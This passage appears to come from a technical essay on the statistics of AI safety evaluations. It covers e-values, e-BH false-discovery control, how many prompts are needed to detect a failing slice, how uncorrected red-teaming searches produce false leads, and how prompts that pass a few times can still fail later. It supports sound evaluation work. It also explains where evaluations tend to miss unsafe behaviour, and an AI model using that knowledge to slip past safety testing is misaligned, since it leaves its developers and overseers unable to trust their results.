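Category B has the higher average severity, but the evidence that A exceeds the tolerated average is slightly stronger because A's total comes from more failures. The e-value should therefore not be used as a severity score. The two lower bounds are almost equal, so we can't tell from these data which category is worse.

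Ranking by harm can exaggerate the worst category even more than ranking by failure rate, because a few severe responses can dominate a category's average. Suppose every category has a true failure rate of 5%, and one failure in five has a severity of 0.9 while the others have 0.2. If non-failures count as zero, the true average severity per response is 0.017 in every category. The worst of 200 categories will have a measured average of about 0.07, four times the true value. If the evaluator ranks by failure rate instead, the worst category's measured rate will be three times the true rate.

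The same remedies apply. Since e-BY allows any selection rule, the evaluator can rank categories by harm and still report intervals for failure rates. They can also report an average severity alongside the rate for each of the 20 categories. That makes 40 intervals out of a possible 400, so each stays at the 99% level.

Evaluators should fix the severity score for each kind of harm in advance. On a scale of 0 to 10, ten minor harms scored 1 count as much as one catastrophe scored 10, and many people would reject that weighting. If an evaluator tries several scales and publishes the one with the most alarming result, every scale they tried has to count towards m. For harms with a tolerated rate of zero, the evaluator should report each confirmed case separately instead of averaging.

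## Sample size and missed failures

A false alarm in a safety report wastes some of the developer's time, but a missed failure can leave a model in use that helps people build weapons. Someone could therefore fairly object that a safety evaluator should publish every suspicious result and accept the false alarms.

Missing a real failure is worse than checking a false one, and that should affect what the evaluator investigates. If it is 20 times as bad, any slice with more than a 1-in-21 chance of containing a real failure is worth checking. But an unreliable list also does harm. When Madras and colleagues asked models to describe their own habits, each run on a text task produced an average of 7.5 patterns, and only one held up on new queries. A developer who tried to fix all of them would waste more than four fifths of the effort. The team also cites research showing that people distrust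 systems they consider unreliable, but those studies are about chatbots that invent facts, so they are only indirect evidence about safety reports. Still, a developer who has chased six problems that don't exist will probably read the next list less carefully.

### Supported findings and unconfirmed leads

An evaluator can investigate a slice without claiming that it fails, so a practical compromise is to report results in two tiers. The first tier contains supported findings, the slices that e-BH or another method with a guarantee allows the evaluator to report. The second contains unconfirmed leads, including slices that look bad but fall short of that standard and patterns that someone noticed while reading transcripts. The FDR guarantee covers only the first tier, so it doesn't apply to a combined total such as "25 failing categories".

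In the running example, e-BH reports 20 of the 200 categories. Suppose five of the others have seven failures in 50 prompts. If all 180 unreported categories had a true failure rate of exactly 5%, about two would reach seven failures by chance, so the five are worth checking. Testing each on 50 fresh prompts would take 250 prompts in total. These categories were in the original slice family, so the evaluator can multiply the old e-value of 10 by the new one. Another seven failures would raise a category's e-value to about 102, above the 95 needed to report 21 categories. A category with a true rate of 20% gets at least seven new failures 90% of the time, while one with a true rate of 5% or less does so at most 1.2% of the time. A category suggested by reading the transcripts would have to start again from an e-value of 1.

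If the evaluator also publishes the shorter list of four categories with FWER control, it belongs among the supported findings too.

The evaluator can rank the leads by possible harm instead of by e-value. For a very dangerous topic, a developer might reasonably restrict the model's answers while the evaluator is still running the fresh prompts.

### How many prompts a slice needs

A failing slice can only become a supported finding if it has enough prompts. Suppose the evaluator bets on a failure rate of q and the true rate is also q. A failure then multiplies the stake by q/0.05 and a pass multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.95. On average, each prompt adds

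g = q · ln(q/0.05) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/0.95)

to the logarithm of the stake. This is the expected log growth of the bet. For e-BH to report the slice on its own, the stake has to grow from 1 to m/α, so its logarithm has to rise by ln(m/α). The number of prompts is therefore about

n ≈ ln(m/α) / g.

For a true rate of 20%, g is 0.2 · 1.386 − 0.8 · 0.172, or about 0.140. With 200 categories and α = 10%, ln(2,000) is 7.6, so the category needs about 54 prompts.

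| True failure rate | Log growth per prompt | Prompts needed alone, m = 200 | Prompts needed alone, m = 1,210 | Prompts needed in a report of 20, m = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.0057 | 1,320 | 1,640 | 800 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 370 | 460 | 220 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 54 | 67 | 33 |
| 50% | 0.830 | 9 | 11 | 6 |

*Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) proves a version of this formula for an evaluator who keeps adding prompts until the stake reaches its target. The average number of prompts is never below the ratio, and it approaches the ratio as the error level shrinks. At a true rate of 20%, the average exceeds the ratio by no more than ten prompts, because the last failure can raise the stake to at most four times the target. A more sophisticated test wouldn't help much, because *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*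 (2025) proves that the same ratio is a lower limit on the average number of prompts for every sequential test that keeps to the error level and is certain to detect a real failure eventually.

If the number of prompts is fixed, the formula gives roughly even odds of detection. With 54 prompts, a category with a true rate of 20% reaches an e-value of 2,000 about 53% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 90 prompts. The running suite has only 50 prompts per category, so the chance of detection is 42%.

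Adding hypotheses requires few extra prompts because m appears only inside a logarithm. At a true rate of 20%, going from 200 slices to 1,210 adds 13 prompts per slice, and even a million slices would require only about 115 prompts in each. Small slices are a bigger problem. A subcategory in the suite has ten prompts, and with a bet on 50% it needs six failures to be reportable alone, which happens 0.6% of the time at a true rate of 20%. Giving all 1,000 subcategories 67 prompts each would take 67,000 prompts, nearly seven times the current suite. An evaluator can therefore add overlapping slices to the family freely, but should be careful about spreading the prompts thinly over many narrow topics.

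Loosening α doesn't help much either. Doubling it to 20% saves five prompts per slice when the true rate is 20%. Madras and colleagues also saw a small effect when they tightened the target for DISCO, their method that searches and tests at the same time. Lowering the target from 10% to 2.5% reduced the average number of true patterns from 7.1 to 6.6 on text tasks and from 6.9 to 6.7 on image tasks.

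The table's figures hold only if the bet matches the true rate. If the evaluator bets on 20% and the true rate is 15%, the category needs about 123 prompts instead of 108. If the true rate is 10%, the stake tends to shrink as prompts are added, which makes the failure harder to detect. Splitting the first dollar equally between bets on 10%, 20% and 50% protects against this. It requires at most eight extra prompts at a true rate of 20%, and 53 at a true rate of 10%. The figures are also for independent prompts, so a category made of paraphrases needs far more.

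An evaluator who generates prompts during the evaluation can use fewer of them by dropping slices that start badly. Madras and colleagues dropped any slice whose running e-value fell below 0.99. In the example suite, with batches of ten prompts and a bet on a 20% failure rate, this rule would have a 38% chance of dropping a category after the first batch even if its true failure rate were 20%. Slices dropped this early belong among the leads if the topic is dangerous.

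The evaluator can also give more weight, in advance, to the categories where a missed failure would be worst. If 20 weapons categories get a weight of 4 and the other 180 get 2/3, a weapons category needs an e-value of 500 on its own and any other category needs 3,000. Ten failures are then enough for a weapons category, while the others still need 11. Lowering the tolerated failure rate for weapons from 5% to 1% has a larger effect, reducing the number of prompts needed from 54 to 18 when the true failure rate is 20%.

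### True patterns lost to the correction

When Madras and colleagues added an e-BH step, they lost 36% of their true patterns on average, but the loss varied greatly between search methods. The table shows averages per run on the text tasks. A pattern counts as true if it had a p-value of at most 0.05 on 100 new queries.

| Search method | Patterns reported without e-BH | Of these, true | Patterns reported with e-BH | Of these, true |
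|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Even coverage of fixed categories | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fewer categories, repeated samples | 7.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 7.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Searching with even coverage lost three quarters of its true patterns, while adaptive red-teaming lost a sixth. For the investigator agent, e-BH removed one true pattern per run and more than three that had failed to replicate. Part of the loss comes from using half of the queries for testing instead of searching.

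Boosting, which Wang and Ramdas introduced together with e-BH, is one way to recover power. The procedure compares e-values only with the thresholds m/α, m/(2α), m/(3α) and so on, so an e-value of 5,150 counts no more than one of 2,000. The evaluator can round every e-value down to the nearest threshold without changing the report. In the running suite, the rounded e-value of a category with a true rate of exactly 5% averages only 0.52, although a valid e-value may average as much as 1. The evaluator may therefore multiply all the e-values by a constant before rounding, as long as the rounded e-value for such a category still averages at most 1.

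For the bet on 20%, that constant can be 2.18. A category on its own then needs 10 failures instead of 11, and a category in a report of 20 needs eight instead of nine. A category with a true failure rate of 20% has an 81% chance of getting into a report of 20, up from 69%.

Boosting requires the evaluator to know how the e-values are distributed when a slice is acceptable. In the suite, the binomial distribution gives this, but only if the prompts within a category are independent. The boosting constant also depends on α, so the evaluator must fix α in advance. When they multiply in evidence from fresh prompts, they should start from the original e-value, because the boosted one no longer has an expected value of at most 1. Madras and colleagues already used boosting in their experiments, so it can't recover any of the 36%.

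A stronger form of boosting uses the joint distribution of the e-values. In simulations at α = 5%, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* found that it closed much of the gap between e-BH and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. The gain was largest when the e-values were designed for the wrong effect size, where plain e-BH found very little even when the real effects were large. But safety evaluators rarely know the joint distribution, because shared templates and judges make the slices' results dependent in ways nobody has measured. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) also describes boosting for closed e-BH, but this requires the distribution of average e-values over sets of slices, which depends on the joint distribution too.

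Closed e-BH without boosting requires no extra knowledge. On the returns of 200 cryptocurrencies, Xu and colleagues found that it raised the number of discoveries from 12 to 28 at α = 5% for one trading strategy, and from 44 to 105 at α = 20%. Nobody knows how many of these coins had positive expected returns, so some of these discoveries may be false. The method helps most when many slices have moderate evidence. When only one category in the suite fails, it saves less than one prompt.

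Counting the slices after the search also helps. DISCO, which does this, found about two thirds more true patterns than the version that fixes the count in advance. Most of the gain on image tasks came from one task about left- and right-handed people, where the average rose from 8.2 to 13.2.

Both versions also found more true patterns than any of the uncorrected searches, the best of which averaged 4.0 on text and 3.7 on images. The uncorrected searches had a maximum list length, which may have lowered their averages. Even so, this result weakens the objection that controlling false alarms must mean finding fewer real failures. A search that uses test results to decide where to query next can find more real failures with fewer false alarms.

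### Why an unreported slice has not passed

A slice missing from the list of failures may still be unsafe, though a reader may assume otherwise. In the running suite, a category with a true failure rate of 15%, three times the tolerated rate, has only a 12% chance of being reportable on its own. Even in a report of 20, the chance is 33%.

Good overall results can be just as misleading. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives an example in which an auditor draws 400 tasks at random from a system's traffic. The auditor certifies the system if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5%, which allows up to 11 failures. The system fails 15% of the time in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the traffic, and 2% of the time elsewhere. The auditor certifies this system with probability 0.849.

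A larger audit makes a pass more likely. With 1,600 tasks, the probability of passing is practically 1, because the overall failure rate is low, at 2.13%. The certificate is correct about the system as a whole, but the 400 tasks include only about four from the subgroup, and there is a 52% chance of seeing no failures in four such tasks.

To have an 80% chance of certifying an acceptable subgroup, the auditor needs 312 tasks from that subgroup. If the auditor can't sample it directly and draws tasks in proportion to traffic instead, getting those 312 takes 31,200 tasks in total. These figures are for an invented system, but the arithmetic applies to any small slice.

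To claim that a slice passed, an evaluator has to test the opposite null hypothesis, that its failure rate is above 5%. Zero failures in 50 prompts are not enough, because the 95% upper bound is still 5.8%. If all 200 categories had zero failures, a Bonferroni correction would support only the claim that every rate is below about 15%. The sample-size formula also applies here, with the bet reversed. At the standard of evidence used for failures, a category with a true rate of 1% would need about 307 prompts to pass, nearly six times as many as are needed to detect a category with a true rate of 20%.

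Many practical test suites are much smaller than that. Zhou and colleagues note that practitioners often put together as few as 10 to 50 cases. If ten randomly chosen prompts all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Ruling out a weakness takes many more observations than the few dozen that can sometimes establish one.

A report can prevent this misunderstanding by giving an upper bound on the failure rate for each slice it doesn't list. For a slice with four failures in 50, the entry could read "Not reported as failing. The true failure rate could be as high as 17%."

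### Failures that five responses miss

A prompt the model has handled safely several times may still fail later. A prompt that produces a harmful response once in 100 tries has a 95% chance of passing five times in a row and a 22% chance of passing 150 times in a row.

Broadwater and Broadwater measured how often this happens by comparing their runs of five and 150 responses per prompt for two small open models.

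| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses judged unsafe, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Responses judged unsafe, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in five responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The overall failure rates hardly changed, so five responses per prompt were enough to estimate them. To improve the estimate for a slice, the evaluator should use the budget for new prompts. Repeated sampling matters when a single bad output is unacceptable. If a model fails on a request once in 150 tries and users send that request 10,000 times, it will produce about 67 harmful responses.

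Sampling every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail, using only the text of the prompts and the results of the first five responses. For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the highest-ranked tenth failed in the longer run, and this tenth contained a quarter of all the hidden failures. For Gemma, the highest-ranked tenth contained 18.7% of them. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed is much simpler, and it did almost as well for Qwen. Choosing the longest prompts first was worse than choosing at random for Qwen, but better for Gemma.

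Some of the hidden failures may be errors by the judge model. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 at random, 14% of the prompts that never fail would have at least one flag after 150 responses, which is close to the 16% for Qwen. The result for Gemma limits random errors on that model's responses to about one in 3,900, but the judge may have made more mistakes on Qwen's. A human should read the flagged responses before anyone counts them as failures.
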